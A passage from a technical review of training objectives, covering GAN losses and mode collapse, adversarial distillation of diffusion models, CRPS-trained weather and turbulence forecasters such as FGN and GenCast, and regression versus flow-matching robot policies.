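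*Wasserstein Generative Learning of Conditional Distribution* (Liu, Zhou and colleagues, 2021) limits the critic's slope in both x and y. For bounded data, it proves that the error in the distribution of (x, y) pairs shrinks at least as fast as n^(−1/k), where n is the number of records and k is the total number of input and outcome variables. With ten variables, halving this bound takes 1,024 times as many records. The bound shrinks faster if the data lie on a lower-dimensional set.

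### Mode collapse

A generator that always returns +1 has undergone mode collapse. Its outputs are realistic, but it misses half of the possible outcomes. Its Jensen-Shannon divergence from the fair coin is 0.22, and a generator that matched the coin would bring this to zero. Mode collapse is therefore a failure to reach the optimum, whereas under squared loss a constant output is the optimum.

Mode collapse can persist because the discriminator evaluates one output at a time. If the generator always returns +1, the optimal discriminator assigns ⅓ to +1 and 1 to −1. Moving any output to −1 then raises its score. If all the outputs move there, the optimal scores swap, and moving an output back to +1 raises its score.

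Adversarial training can cycle endlessly even when the outcome is constant. In an example from Xiao and colleagues, the real outcome is always 0, the generator returns a number θ, and the discriminator gives an outcome y the score φ·y. When θ is positive, training makes φ negative, which pushes θ down past 0, and then the process reverses. With the Wasserstein loss and simultaneous steps of size s, each update multiplies the distance from the solution θ = φ = 0 by √(1 + s²), so the cycle slowly widens. Xiao and colleagues tried three other adversarial losses, and training didn't converge with any of them.

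### The conflict with a reconstruction loss

By 2019, most systems for generating images from an input combined the two kinds of loss:

adversarial loss + λ · reconstruction loss.

The adversarial loss sharpened the images, and the reconstruction loss kept training stable. But such models, pix2pix among them, ignored their noise input.

Lee and colleagues proved that the adversarial and reconstruction losses conflict. The adversarial loss is lowest only when the generator's conditional distribution is the true one, while squared loss is lowest only when the output has no variance for a given X, as the three-term decomposition showed. If Y varies for a given X, no generator can minimize both. The same is true of absolute error, except in rare ties such as the fair coin toss.

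The proof does not show which compromise training will reach, but for a single number we can calculate the best one. With the Wasserstein distance plus λ times the squared error, the optimal generator keeps every outcome that lies within 1/(2λ) of the conditional mean and moves all others in to that distance. With the original adversarial objective, the optimal generator for the coin toss replaces some outcomes with 0:

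| Weight λ on squared error | With the Wasserstein distance | With the original objective |
|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | +1 or −1 | +1 or −1 |
| 1 | +0.5 or −0.5 | 0 in 42% of draws, otherwise +1 or −1 |
| 5 | +0.1 or −0.1 | 0 in 99.3% of draws |
| 100 | +0.005 or −0.005 | practically always 0 |

A small weight on the reconstruction loss is therefore harmless for the coin, but any weight, even a small one, cuts off the tails of a normal distribution or narrows its spread. Developers used large weights. In Lee and colleagues' baselines, the reconstruction loss had 100 to 1,000 times the weight of the adversarial loss, although the two losses are not on the same scale.

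Lee and colleagues trained versions of pix2pix with added noise to generate street photographs from label maps, which mark the road, cars and buildings. Training with the adversarial loss alone was too unstable to produce realistic images. Training with absolute error alone was stable, but the images were still unrealistic. Combining the two losses produced attractive images, but those generated from the same label map were almost identical for every noise draw.

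### Matching moments instead of single outputs

They applied the reconstruction loss to the statistics of several outputs. For each input, the generator produces K images. The simplest version compares the average of these images with the recorded photograph. Another version also uses their variance, through the Gaussian likelihood. In the "proxy" versions, a separate network first learns to predict the conditional mean, and if needed the variance, and the generator then has to match these predictions. The true conditional distribution has the mean and variance that these losses aim for, so in principle they are compatible with the adversarial loss.

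Each method generated 20 photographs for each of 300 inputs. The diversity score is the average difference between photographs for the same input, measured on the features of a pretrained network. For realism, 33 people saw each image for half a second and judged whether it was real. A score of 0 means they made no mistakes, and 1 means they could not tell real images from generated ones.

| Method | Realism | Diversity |
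|---|---|---|
| Pix2pix with noise | 0.22 | 0.004 |
| BicycleGAN | 0.16 | 0.191 |
| Mean, compared with the photograph | 0.54 | 0.299 |
| Mean and variance, compared with the photograph | 0.14 | 0.453 |
| Mean, compared with a prediction | 0.49 | 0.519 |
| Mean and variance, compared with predictions | 0.44 | 0.388 |
| Real photographs | 1.00 | 0.559 |

Replacing the reconstruction loss raised diversity from 0.004 to as much as 0.519 and made the images more realistic. Pairs of real photographs scored 0.559, but they show different scenes because each label map has only one photograph. Two versions of the same scene should differ less, so 0.559 is not a target. Four other variants, based on the median instead of the mean, scored no more than 0.20 for realism even though their diversity was between 0.368 and 0.393, so high diversity did not guarantee quality.

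The comparison changed the weight of the loss from 100 to 10 as well as changing its form. In a second experiment that isolates the cause better, Lee and colleagues kept the proxy loss and added the ordinary reconstruction loss with weights from 0 to 100. The variance of the outputs fell as the weight of the reconstruction loss rose.

The new losses needed about 1.5 times as many training steps. Comparing with the recorded image directly was also less stable than comparing with a prediction. Lee and colleagues found no settings that made the direct comparison work for filling in missing parts of faces.

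### Averaging K samples does not remove the penalty

The average of K independent outputs has 1/K of the variance of a single output. Its expected squared error is therefore

E[Var(Y | X)] + E[(m(X) − g(X))²] + E[Var(G | X)]/K,

where g(X) is again the generator's average output. Averaging weakens the pressure to ignore the noise but never removes it. In the coin toss, with the Wasserstein distance, K = 10 and λ = 10, the best outputs are +½ and −½, the same as for a single sample with λ = 1. Without an adversarial loss, the optimum is still complete collapse. Lee and colleagues observed this when they trained with the mean-matching losses alone, and the outputs had almost no variance.

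The leftover penalty may help explain why the method did less well on other tasks. The weight divided by K is 1 for the street photographs, 100 for enlarging small pictures of faces and 83 for filling in missing parts of faces. When all three tasks used the loss that matched the predicted mean and variance, diversity was 69%, 17% and 14% of the figure for real images, respectively. This evidence is only suggestive, because the inputs in the face tasks also determine more of the output, and matching the variance works against the penalty.

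The penalty can be cancelled exactly by subtracting the sample variance of the K outputs, divided by K. For two outputs this leaves

(y − g₁)(y − g₂),

which is the two-sample energy loss at exponent 2. It fixes the mean and leaves everything else to the adversarial loss.

Xiao and colleagues average the discriminator's values instead of the images. Their generator minimises the squared difference between the discriminator's value for a real outcome and its average value for generated ones. In the cycling example, the gradient vanishes when θ reaches 0, whatever φ is, and training converges. With a finite number of generated samples, this loss also penalises variance, but in the discriminator's values.

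### Rewarding diversity and recovering the noise

A more direct approach rewards the generator when different noise gives different outputs. Yang, Hong and colleagues (2019), in *Diversity-sensitive Conditional Generative Adversarial Networks*, add a reward for

E[min(‖G(x, z₁) − G(x, z₂)‖ / ‖z₁ − z₂‖, τ)],

where the cap τ stops the ratio from growing without limit. They call the method DSGAN. Unlike the spread term in the energy loss, this reward is not balanced to make the true distribution optimal, so its weight matters. If one subtracts λE|G − G′| from an exact Wasserstein loss, for example, the true distribution remains optimal for λ up to ½. With a larger λ, the loss has no minimum, just as when the spread term in the energy loss has too much weight.

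*Toward Multimodal Image-to-Image Translation* introduces BicycleGAN, which uses an encoder trained to recover the noise from the generated image. If the output does not depend on the noise, the encoder cannot recover it and the loss is high. BicycleGAN also includes a variational autoencoder.

Recovering the noise is an imperfect test of diversity. An output of 0.001Z is almost constant, but an encoder can multiply it by 1,000 to recover Z. Yang and colleagues argue that a good encoder would not be so sensitive to tiny changes. The test can also penalise a correct generator. For example, if a generator simulates a coin toss by returning the sign of a normal Z, the encoder cannot recover the size of Z from the output.

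Yang and colleagues compared the two approaches with an ordinary conditional GAN. Lower FID and higher diversity are better:

| Task | Measure | Conditional GAN | BicycleGAN | DSGAN |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Labels to images | FID | 85.07 | 62.95 | 57.20 |
| | Diversity | 0.01 | 0.15 | 0.18 |
| Maps to images | FID | 90.08 | 55.53 | 49.92 |
| | Diversity | 0.02 | 0.11 | 0.13 |
| Edges to photographs | FID | 31.80 | 20.27 | 23.06 |
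| | Diversity | 0.02 | 0.11 | 0.12 |

Human judges found no clear difference in realism. DSGAN kept the reconstruction loss, so its reward works by counteracting the variance penalty. The table uses a reward weight of 8. Raising the weight to 20 on the first task increased diversity only to 0.20 and worsened FID to 191. BicycleGAN's encoder approach was more sensitive to the size of the noise input. When that input grew from 8 numbers to 256, BicycleGAN's FID rose from 62.95 to 111.45, while DSGAN's rose from 57.20 to 60.79.

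### Adversarial losses in 2025 and 2026

Diffusion models have replaced GANs as the main method for generating high-quality images. Mao and colleagues attribute this to stable training by regression, broad coverage of the possible outcomes and flexible conditioning. But diffusion models need many steps per sample, and adversarial losses are still common when distilling them into faster models. SDXL-Lightning and DMD2 use adversarial losses for images, and APT uses them for one-step video.

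Lin and colleagues explain that a few-step model lacks the capacity to reproduce a many-step model's outputs exactly, so losses that compare outputs point by point can leave some blur. An adversarial loss only requires outputs to fit the distribution.

Adversarial distillation is closely related to score distillation, which trains the student using the difference between the teacher's and student's score functions. For the optimal discriminator, log(D/(1 − D)) equals log p − log q, where p and q are the teacher's and student's densities. The gradient of this quantity with respect to the outcome is the difference between the two scores. *Efficient Hybrid Distillation* (2026) uses this relationship to combine the two methods.

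Most recent systems combine them. *High-Fidelity Two-Step Image Generation via Teacher-Aligned End-to-End Distillation* (2026) builds its discriminator from a frozen copy of a diffusion model with small trainable parts on top. Its "real" examples are images from an eight-step teacher, so the student learns the teacher's distribution, including any gaps in it. *AdvDMD* (Wang, Li and colleagues, 2026) also uses the discriminator as a reward model for reinforcement learning. Its four-step version of the image generator SD3.5 scored higher than the original 40-step model on DPG-Bench, a test of how well images follow detailed prompts.

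An adversarial loss can also be enough without score distillation. *ROAD* (Li, You and Huang, 2026) turned SDXL into a one-step generator using a single adversarial loss and real images. The generator's FID was 11.03, against 19.29 for the original multi-step model and 15.23 for the best earlier one-step model in their comparison. It used less than a ninth of the GPU time of a version of DMD2 to match that version's best FID. But Li and colleagues chose the version with the best FID, which favours their model on that measure. FID also compares whole collections of images, so it does not show how much the images for a single prompt vary.

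Training needed several stabilising measures. The discriminator reads features from a frozen image network. Training collapsed with an ordinary transformer on top of these features, so Li and colleagues limited how strongly the transformer's output could change with its input. Training then worked but later deteriorated, because the generator and discriminator had adapted to the fixed random mixture in which the discriminator received the features. Drawing a new mixture every 5,000 steps lowered the best FID from 14.54 to 12.08, and a stronger penalty on the discriminator's gradients lowered it to 11.03. A larger feature network made the result worse, which the researchers attribute to the balance between the generator and discriminator.

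Lin and colleagues trained a one-step generator adversarially from scratch. With a standard transformer, ordinary GAN training diverged. They trace part of the problem to the many correct ways of assigning noise to outcomes. In the coin toss, returning the sign of Z and returning the opposite sign are equally good, so the generator can drift between them. To make one assignment preferable, they add a squared penalty:

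E‖G(Z) − Z‖².

This penalty resembles a reconstruction loss, but it compares the generator's output with the input noise instead of the recorded outcome. In the coin toss, returning the sign of Z gives a penalty of 0.40, returning the opposite sign gives 3.60, and always returning 0 gives 1. The penalty therefore favours a correct generator over a collapsed one. But if its weight is too large, the generator copies the noise, so Lin and colleagues reduce the weight during training. On 256-by-256-pixel ImageNet images, their one-step models reached an FID of 2.38, or 1.94 with 112 layers. The drifting model, which uses no discriminator, reached a lower FID.

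## Measured comparisons in weather and turbulence models

Weather forecasting offers unusually close comparisons between training objectives. Google DeepMind trained three global models with similar networks and largely the same data, using squared loss for GraphCast, diffusion for GenCast, and the CRPS for FGN. Turbulence simulations allow more controlled experiments, because a researcher can change the loss and keep almost everything else the same.

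### How a deterministic atmosphere becomes random

The equations of air flow are deterministic, but a forecast starts from an incomplete description of the air. Anything smaller than the model's grid spacing is missing, and instruments leave gaps at larger scales. Brolly (2026), in *Stochasticity and probabilistic trajectory scoring are essential for data-driven closures*, splits the full state into a resolved part, which the model follows, and an unresolved part. Many unresolved parts are compatible with the same resolved part, and each leads to a different future, so the resolved part determines only a probability distribution over futures.

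This can happen quickly even under a simple rule. Suppose we double a number between 0 and 1 at every step and drop the whole part, so that 0.7 becomes 0.4. The uncertainty also doubles at each step, so if we know the starting value to within about 0.001, the uncertainty covers the whole interval after ten steps. If we then write +1 for a value above ½ and −1 for a value below it, we get the fair coin toss of the running example, although the rule contains no randomness.

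Under squared loss, the best forecast depends on how far ahead the target is. One step ahead, the uncertainty is tiny, so a network can learn the doubling rule almost exactly. Applying that rule repeatedly gives values that keep moving across the whole interval, as the real ones do. But after ten steps they are unrelated to the real values, and their average squared error is about 1/6. Always predicting ½ halves that error to 1/12, so training on longer forecasts pushes the network towards predicting a constant.

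### What averaging does to a weather map

Small weather features become unpredictable sooner than large ones, so they disappear from the mean first. Suppose a forecast gets the shape of a wave right but not its position, and the position error is normal with a standard deviation of 100 km. Averaging over the possible positions multiplies the height of a wave of length L kilometres by

exp(−2π² · 100² / L²).

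Waves 2,000 km long keep 95% of their height, waves of 500 km keep 45%, and waves of 200 km keep less than 1%. This reduction in height shows up in the power spectrum, which measures how much a map varies at each length scale.

Extremes shrink for the same reason. If a storm is a bell-shaped dip in air pressure, 50 hectopascals deep with a standard deviation of 50 km, and its position is uncertain by 100 km both east–west and north–south, the average of the possible pressure maps has a wider dip only 10 hectopascals deep. Every possible storm is 50 hectopascals deep, and an ensemble, a set of forecasts sampled from the distribution, can keep that depth in each forecast.

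GraphCast (2023) is the best-known weather model trained with squared loss. It forecasts global weather in six-hour steps on a 0.25-degree grid (about 28 km). Its developers trained it on ERA5, a reconstruction of past weather, using data from 1979 to 2017. During training, they lengthened the forecasts from one step to 12, or three days (Nath, Sow and colleagues, 2026, *Suitable Measures for the Potential Operational Utility of AI NWP Rainfall Forecasts*). Models of this generation rival the best physical models in average accuracy, but Brolly reports that GraphCast and a similar model, FourCastNet, tend to lose fine-scale variability at long lead times.

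### Turbulence models trained on whole trajectories

Brolly measured this loss in two-layer quasi-geostrophic turbulence, an idealised model of large-scale flow in the atmosphere and ocean. A fine-grid simulation served as the truth. A coarse simulation of the same flow needs a closure, a term that represents the effect of the missing small scales, and a convolutional network supplied this term at each two-hour step.

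The deterministic and stochastic closures used the same network, except that the stochastic one also received a map of random numbers. The stochastic closure minimised the energy score, and the deterministic one minimised the distance between the forecast and the true state, which is what the energy score reduces to for a single forecast. Each closure ran inside the coarse simulation over a training window, and the loss averaged the errors at every lead time in the window. Training used 100 simulated years, and testing used another 100.

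At each lead time, squared error penalises the variance of the forecast at full weight, as in the earlier derivation. Over a long window, the true conditional mean approaches the long-run average, so the later loss terms favour forecasts close to that average. Because the same network weights produce every step, fitting these terms also dampens the short-range behaviour. Brolly proves that other point losses have the same problem. Under a strictly proper scoring rule, the best long-range forecast is instead the long-run distribution of the flow.

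The main test was whether a free-running 100-year simulation had the right energy at each length scale. Brolly's error measure is the average squared logarithm of the ratio between simulated and true energy. The last column below converts it into a typical percentage error:

| Closure, with its best window | Spectrum error | Typical error in energy |
|---|---|---|
| None | 0.229 | 61% |
| Deterministic | 0.056 | 27% |
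| Stochastic | 0.0037 | 6% |

The deterministic closure lost energy at scales below about 25 km and gave overly smooth maps. It performed best with a window of about 24 days and got worse with longer ones, while the stochastic closure kept improving with longer windows until it levelled off. Neither closure minimised the spectrum error directly, so the spectrum error is a fairer test than the energy score, on which the stochastic closure also did better.

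Despite their random input, stochastic closures trained on windows shorter than two days, including those trained one step at a time, became unstable during the 100-year runs. Deterministic closures needed windows of at least four days to remain stable. Brolly attributes this to memory effects: the flow's past contains information about the unresolved scales, but the closure receives only the present state, and one-step training does not correct the errors that build up as a result.

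### GenCast and AIFS-CRPS

GenCast uses diffusion to generate the weather 12 hours ahead from noise and the two previous states, then uses the result as input for the next step. *Skillful joint probabilistic weather forecasting from marginals* (Alet, Price and colleagues, 2025) describes it as the first machine-learning model to clearly outperform ENS, the physics-based ensemble of the European Centre for Medium-Range Weather Forecasts (ECMWF). GenCast is slow because each forecast step takes many passes through the network.

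ECMWF's own AIFS-CRPS needs only one pass per step. It feeds in separate noise at each location and trains with a variant of the CRPS called "almost fair". The ordinary fair estimate has a blind spot. If all members of an ensemble but one match the outcome exactly, the estimate is zero however far away the last one is. The almost fair version reduces the weight on the spread term slightly, to

w = 1 − (1 − α)/M,

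where M is the number of members and α lies between 0 and 1. With eight members and α = 0.95, w is 0.994. A stray member now always adds something to the loss, and the price is a small bias towards too little spread.

### How FGN turns 32 random numbers into a global map

FGN (functional generative network) also takes one pass per step, but it uses far less noise. It draws one vector of 32 independent normal numbers at each step of each forecast. The output has about 87 million numbers, with 84 weather variables at each of roughly a million grid points.

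The noise enters through the normalisation layers, which multiply each signal by a scale and add an offset. In an ordinary network these scales and offsets are fixed after training. In FGN they depend on the noise vector ε, so each draw in effect gives a slightly different network:

θ = θ* + Δ·ε.

Here θ* is the average set of parameters, and the matrix Δ determines how each of the 32 numbers shifts them. Training adjusts both. Forecasters who use physical simulations do something similar when they perturb a simulation's parameters to create an ensemble.

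These perturbations represent randomness in the weather. To represent uncertainty about the model itself, Alet and colleagues trained four networks from different random starts and took an equal number of forecasts from each. The loss is a weighted average of the fair CRPS of two draws, computed separately for every variable at every location.

### Why the maps are coherent

As the two-number example showed, such a loss would allow FGN to produce impossible maps even if the range of temperatures in every town was right. The shared noise makes this unlikely. Suppose the forecast at each place is (1 + 0.2Z) times a local input, and two neighbouring places have inputs of 1.0 and 1.1. If both places use the same Z, their forecasts are 1.20 and 1.32 when Z = 1, and 0.80 and 0.88 when Z = −1. If each place had its own Z, the forecasts could be 1.20 and 0.88. The score at each place is the same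 either way, but shared noise makes places with similar weather change together.

FGN applies its 32 numbers in the same way across the whole globe, so for a given input its forecasts can vary in only 32 independent ways. Alet and colleagues speculate that the easiest way to get every location right under this constraint is to learn how the locations are related.

Training on rollouts could also help, because an incoherent map at one step would probably worsen the scores at later ones. FGN's last training stages use forecasts of up to eight steps, or two days. Rollout training isn't essential, though, since a smaller version of FGN with a single network and no rollout training still beat GenCast on almost every measure.

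Limiting the noise vector to 32 numbers may be too restrictive. Some humidity maps contain a faint honeycomb pattern that follows the network's internal mesh. Alet and colleagues suspect that the limit forces some neighbouring points to vary together when they shouldn't, and suggest trying a slightly longer vector.

When a model has fewer outputs, the loss can score part of the dependence between them directly. *STIPP* (Landry, Gouttevin and colleagues, 2026) forecasts four weather variables every hour for 42 hours at 122 stations in the French Alps. Its energy score treats each 42-hour series as one vector, so the loss covers the relations between hours, but relations between stations still depend on the shared noise. Landry and colleagues doubt that an energy score over a whole global forecast would detect all the relevant structure with the few samples that are practical in training, which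 agrees with the earlier calculation for 10,000 variables.

### FGN against GenCast

Alet and colleagues compared 56-member ensembles from the two models over all of 2023, using ECMWF's operational analyses as the truth. FGN's CRPS was better for 99.9% of the combinations of variable, height and lead time, by 6.5% on average. The root-mean-square error of its ensemble mean was 5.8% lower on average.

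The maps were tested on quantities that depend on several outputs at once. FGN's CRPS was 8.7% better for regional averages and 7.5% better for regional maxima, over regions from 120 to 3,828 km across. It was 4.8% better for wind speed, which combines two predicted wind components. These advantages shrank at longer lead times.

FGN's power spectra generally matched the real ones even after 15 days, with no loss of fine detail. The main flaw was a small excess of energy at wavelengths of about 100 km in some variables. FGN's forecasts were as useful for decisions as GenCast's for temperatures beyond the 99.99th percentile, and more useful for equally extreme winds.

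FGN and GenCast differ in more than their loss. Each of FGN's four networks has about 180 million parameters, compared with 57 million for GenCast, and FGN takes six-hour steps instead of 12-hour ones. The success of the smaller version suggests that size was not the main reason for FGN's results. The comparison shows at least that scoring each location separately can work as well as diffusion, which models the whole map jointly. FGN is also eight times faster than GenCast and produces a 15-day forecast in under a minute on one Google AI chip. Google now recommends an FGN-based model, WeatherNext 2, for new projects and keeps GraphCast and GenCast available for research.

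### The 2026 cyclone model

*Operational tropical cyclone forecasting with AI* (Alet, Andersson and colleagues, Nature, August 2026) introduced WeatherNext Cyclones, which is an FGN. Its training objective is the CRPS at each location, estimated from two ensemble members (Nature, *Peer Review File*, 2026). The developers trained it on global weather maps and records of nearly 5,000 storms. They turned each storm record into extra map layers, one giving the probability that a cyclone exists at each point and others giving properties such as its wind speed.

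On average, the model's forecasts of storm track, intensity and wind structure were as accurate as forecasts that leading models made a day later. Google DeepMind's *WeatherNext* (2026) reports three-day errors of around 100 km for position and 11 knots for wind speed. In 2026 the model began producing 1,000 scenarios per storm instead of 50. If a dangerous outcome has a 1% chance, 50 independent samples from the true distribution will miss it 61% of the time, while 1,000 samples will almost never miss it.

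One referee worried that scoring each location separately could distort the structure of storms and their surroundings. The referee asked for tests of spectra, correlations and long rollouts, and considered most concerns resolved after the revision. Another referee pointed out that the published errors cover only cases in which every model predicted a storm, which favours models that miss many storms but forecast the rest well.

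Live forecasts have supported these results. By September 2026, Google DeepMind's hurricane model had the most accurate track forecasts of any publicly available guidance in the Atlantic and in the eastern and central Pacific, as Lowry (2026) reported in *The AI Model that Continues to Blow Away the Competition*.

These results do not show how much the CRPS contributed, because the model also learned from storm records that most weather models don't use. ECMWF's experience suggests that these records matter. *Improving tropical cyclone intensity forecasts with a simple AI correction* shows that ECMWF's deterministic AI model and its AI ensemble both predicted too weak a storm for Hurricane Fausto in July 2026. A separate correction brought the forecasts close to the observed strength. Global weather maps are too coarse to contain a hurricane's peak winds, and a model trained with a scoring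 rule can only learn the distribution in its training data.

### Overfitting in long single steps

The models above reach long lead times in many short steps. Predicting several days ahead in one step is harder, even with a strictly proper loss. *Proper Scoring Rule-based Diffusion for Probabilistic Weather Forecasting* tested this with several networks trained on the CRPS. At lead times of 12 hours and one day, the loss on held-out data generally kept improving. At three and five days, it improved at first and then got worse while the training loss kept falling, a sign that the networks were memorising outcomes.

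The remedy was distributional diffusion, in which the network also receives a noised copy of the future weather during training. At maximum noise, the task is ordinary forecasting. The same weights handle every noise level, so the easier tasks at low noise help the network learn how the present relates to the future. To make a forecast, the program supplies pure noise and runs the network once. For the FGN architecture, the normalised CRPS changed as follows:

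| Lead time | CRPS training | With noised futures | Improvement |
|---|---|---|---|
| 12 hours | 0.0581 | 0.0577 | 0.7% |
| 1 day | 0.0792 | 0.0778 | 1.8% |
| 3 days | 0.1868 | 0.1692 | 9.4% |
| 5 days | 0.2463 | 0.2290 | 7.0% |

Both versions have the same optimum in theory, so the gain at three and five days comes from learning better with limited data.

### How reliable the predicted ranges are

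A reliable 90% interval contains the true value 90% of the time. *Reliability of Probabilistic Emulation of Physical Systems* checked this for networks that imitate four simulated systems on a 64-by-64 grid. It compared CRPS training, using eight draws, with flow matching, using 50 steps. Each network had about 80 million parameters and up to 94 GPU-hours of training. The coverage error is the average gap between the intended and actual frequencies, over intervals from 5% to 95%:

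| System | Coverage error, CRPS | Coverage error, flow matching |
|---|---|---|
| Swirling flow with diffusion | 0.04 | 0.02 |
| Buoyant fluid | 0.12 | 0.28 |
| Reacting chemicals | 0.20 | 0.18 |
| Quantum fluid | 0.04 | 0.24 |

For the buoyant fluid, the flow-matching intervals contained the truth too rarely, missing their intended frequency by an average of 28 percentage points. CRPS training was far better on two systems and slightly worse on the other two. CRPS-trained models also produced samples over 40 times faster, in about 15 milliseconds each against 650 to 715, but each pass through the training data took about seven times as long.

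The objective was probably not the main cause of the gap. The flow-matching models worked on compressed maps. Flow-matching models trained on the full maps had coverage comparable to that of the CRPS models, although sampling remained much slower. Compression did not noticeably harm CRPS training.

Both methods usually became less reliable over 100-step rollouts. In some runs with the CRPS, coverage deteriorated while the loss on held-out data was still improving, so the researchers chose which version of the network to keep using a separate score for intervals. The four simulations are deterministic, and apart from one hidden variable in the quantum fluid, the starting state determines the outcome. The spread therefore has to represent the network's own errors, and overfitting makes it too small. Conformal prediction, which adjusts the intervals afterwards using held-out cases, improved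 them.

### Rainfall over Africa

A similar adjustment can turn a squared-loss forecast into a probabilistic one. Nath and colleagues compared GraphCast, GenCast, FGN and ECMWF's physical ensemble on rainfall across Africa, using three datasets that combine satellite and rain-gauge observations. For each model, they used past cases to estimate the distribution of observed rainfall for each forecast amount. They assumed only that heavier rain is more likely when the forecast is higher. They fitted these distributions separately for each lead time and climate zone and tested them on years left out of the fit.

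After this recalibration, GraphCast's CRPS was close to FGN's, though FGN did better at longer lead times. Where differences were statistically significant, both models beat the physical ensemble by a median of about 5% in most seasons and lead times. The physical model did better in dry, high areas, where its finer grid represents mountains more accurately.

The design favours GraphCast, because Nath and colleagues reduced each ensemble to its mean before recalibrating it. They found this more effective than using all the members, but it discards any information in the ensemble's spread about a particular day. The study therefore mainly compares how informative the models' central forecasts are. FGN's lead at long range fits the earlier point about repeated prediction, since averaging many sampled futures gives a better mean than running one deterministic forecast forward.

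In dry areas, the results were different when forecasts were compared with one set of observations, CHIRPS. All the models did worse there than a forecast based on past climate, but GraphCast was worse by only about 0.001 mm per hour, compared with 0.015 to 0.02 for the others. Nath and colleagues suggest two explanations. The more convincing one is that CHIRPS records zero rain wherever the long-term average is zero, which gives dry forecasts better scores. The other is that GraphCast's training favours a sharp choice between rain and no rain, which is hard to reconcile with squared loss, since the best forecast under that loss is light rain wherever rain is possible.

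Recalibration gives a separate distribution for each place, which is enough for a farmer who needs the chance of rain on one field. The risk of a river flooding depends on the total rain across its basin, so estimating it requires the probability that heavy rain falls in many places at once. The recalibrated GraphCast forecasts do not give that probability.

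## Measured comparisons in robot control

A robot carries out one action at a time, so it may not need to reproduce every action a person might take. Its policy, the function that turns camera images and joint positions into motor commands, often learns through behaviour cloning. People steer the robot through a task, typically a few hundred times, and a network learns to predict their actions from what the robot observed.

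### The argument from averaged actions

Suppose a box stands in the robot's path, and demonstrators steer left (+1) or right (−1) around it equally often. The best prediction under squared loss is the mean, 0, which sends the robot straight into the box. Whether the robot gets past the box is not a linear function of the steering angle, so the linearity test rules out using the mean.

Choosing a side at random at every moment does not work either, because the robot would jitter between the two routes. Policies therefore usually predict an action chunk, a short sequence of future actions. By this argument, the model should learn the distribution of whole chunks and sample one.

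The argument is sound if the training data contain different actions for the same observation and the network averages them. Both conditions can be tested.

### The original case for diffusion

In *Diffusion Policy*, Chi, Xu and colleagues (2023) used a diffusion model to generate action chunks. They reported an average improvement of 46.9% over the best earlier methods on 15 tasks, and named the ability to represent several alternatives as a key advantage. In their example, Push-T, the robot pushes a T-shaped block onto a target and can go around the block on either side. The diffusion policy used both sides about equally often and kept to one side within each run.

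The three main methods compared with diffusion were a recurrent network with a Gaussian mixture output, an energy-based model and a transformer that chose among clusters of actions. All three can represent several alternative actions, and none was the same network trained with squared loss, so these results do not show that averaging was the problem with earlier methods. The choice of network also had a large effect. In Block Push, where the robot pushes two blocks into two squares in any order, diffusion placed both blocks 94% of the time with a transformer but only 11% with a convolutional network.

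### Regression with the same networks

Pan, Anantharaman and colleagues (2025), in *Much Ado About Noising*, made the missing comparison between flow matching and squared loss on 28 benchmarks. They trained network designs built for diffusion and flow policies with each objective, setting the noise and time inputs to zero for regression. They also fine-tuned π0, a large pretrained robot model, with both objectives.

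Regression matched flow matching on most tasks. Flow was more than 5% better on only a handful, mainly those that require high precision, such as the insertion in Tool-Hang. The table shows scores for policies that receive object positions instead of images, using the best saved version of the best network for each method. The last column is a two-pass policy explained below:

| Task | Flow | Regression | Two-pass policy |
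|---|---|---|---|
| Square, mixed-skill demonstrators | 0.90 | 0.94 | 0.92 |
| Push-T | 0.98 | 0.95 | 0.97 |
| Kitchen, all four subtasks | 1.00 | 0.98 | 1.00 |
| Transport, skilled demonstrators | 0.88 | 0.68 | 0.80 |
| Tool-Hang | 0.86 | 0.68 | 0.92 |

Push-T and Kitchen were standard examples of tasks with several valid actions, yet regression did almost as well on them. Averaging over each run's last five saved versions widens the gap somewhat, to 0.95 against 0.89 on Push-T and 0.97 against 0.92 on Kitchen, but narrows it to 0.75 against 0.64 on Tool-Hang.

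Pan and colleagues also tried absolute error, which trains a network to predict the median. It raised one network's best Tool-Hang score from 0.50 to 0.76, but lowered another's from 0.73 to 0.71. Flow scored higher in both cases. When they fine-tuned π0 on LIBERO-10, a set of long tasks, absolute error scored 62.4%, squared error 78.0% and flow 81.6%.

### Averaging a flow policy's actions

Averaging a flow policy's samples lowered its scores only slightly in tests by Pan and colleagues. They drew 64 samples for each observation and had the robot carry out the mean. The score fell from 0.97 to 0.95 on Push-T, from 0.99 to 0.97 on Kitchen and from 0.80 to 0.76 on Tool-Hang. If the policy succeeded by choosing between separate actions, averaging should have lowered the scores much more.

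They also examined samples in situations chosen to be ambiguous and found a single cluster each time. On Push-T, with the robot on the T's axis of symmetry, every sample went to the same side. Chi and colleagues had shown a policy that used both sides, so the result may depend on the trained model and the exact starting point. *PRISM* (2026) notes that people in the Push-T demonstrations split between left and right near the centre of the T, while near its corners most pushed in one direction.

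The Tool-Hang result also suggests why regression does worse there. The average of a perfect flow policy's samples is the conditional mean, which is also the prediction that minimizes squared loss. Averaging the flow policy's samples gave a score of 0.76, while regression networks averaged 0.58 in a closely related test. So the conditional mean was probably a good enough action, and regression learned it less well than the flow policy did.

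In another test, Pan and colleagues removed the randomness from the demonstrations. They ran a trained flow policy with its noise set to zero, kept the successful runs and trained new policies on them:

| Tool-Hang demonstrations | Flow | Regression |
|---|---|---|
| Original, by people | 0.78 | 0.58 |
| Deterministic | 0.72 | 0.64 |

The flow policy still did better when each observation had only one correct action. But the gap shrank from 20 points to 8, so variation in the human demonstrations may explain part of the original gap. The test may also favor flow, because a flow policy produced the new demonstrations, and these may be easier for another flow policy to imitate.

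Pan and colleagues attribute this to sparse data. An observation contains many numbers, and with a few hundred demonstrations, two people rarely take conflicting actions in nearly the same situation. A network can then learn to go left from one position and right from another close by, without averaging the two. In 1,000 Kitchen runs, small differences in the situation led the regression policy to make different choices, and it completed the subtasks in about as many different orders as the flow policy did.

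### A two-pass policy trained by regression

To find out which part of flow matching helps, Pan and colleagues built a policy that keeps the repeated computation and the training noise but does not learn a distribution. They call it the minimal iterative policy, or MIP. For an observation o, a recorded action a and normal noise z, its training loss is

‖π(o, 0, 0) − a‖² + ‖π(o, 0.9a + 0.1z, 0.9) − a‖².

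The last input indicates which pass the network is making. In the first pass, the network predicts the action from the observation alone. In the second, during training, it also receives a slightly noisy copy of the correct action and learns to recover the original. When the robot runs, the correct action isn't available, so the program multiplies the first prediction by 0.9 and feeds it into the second pass instead. The program adds no noise, so the policy always gives the same action for the same observation.

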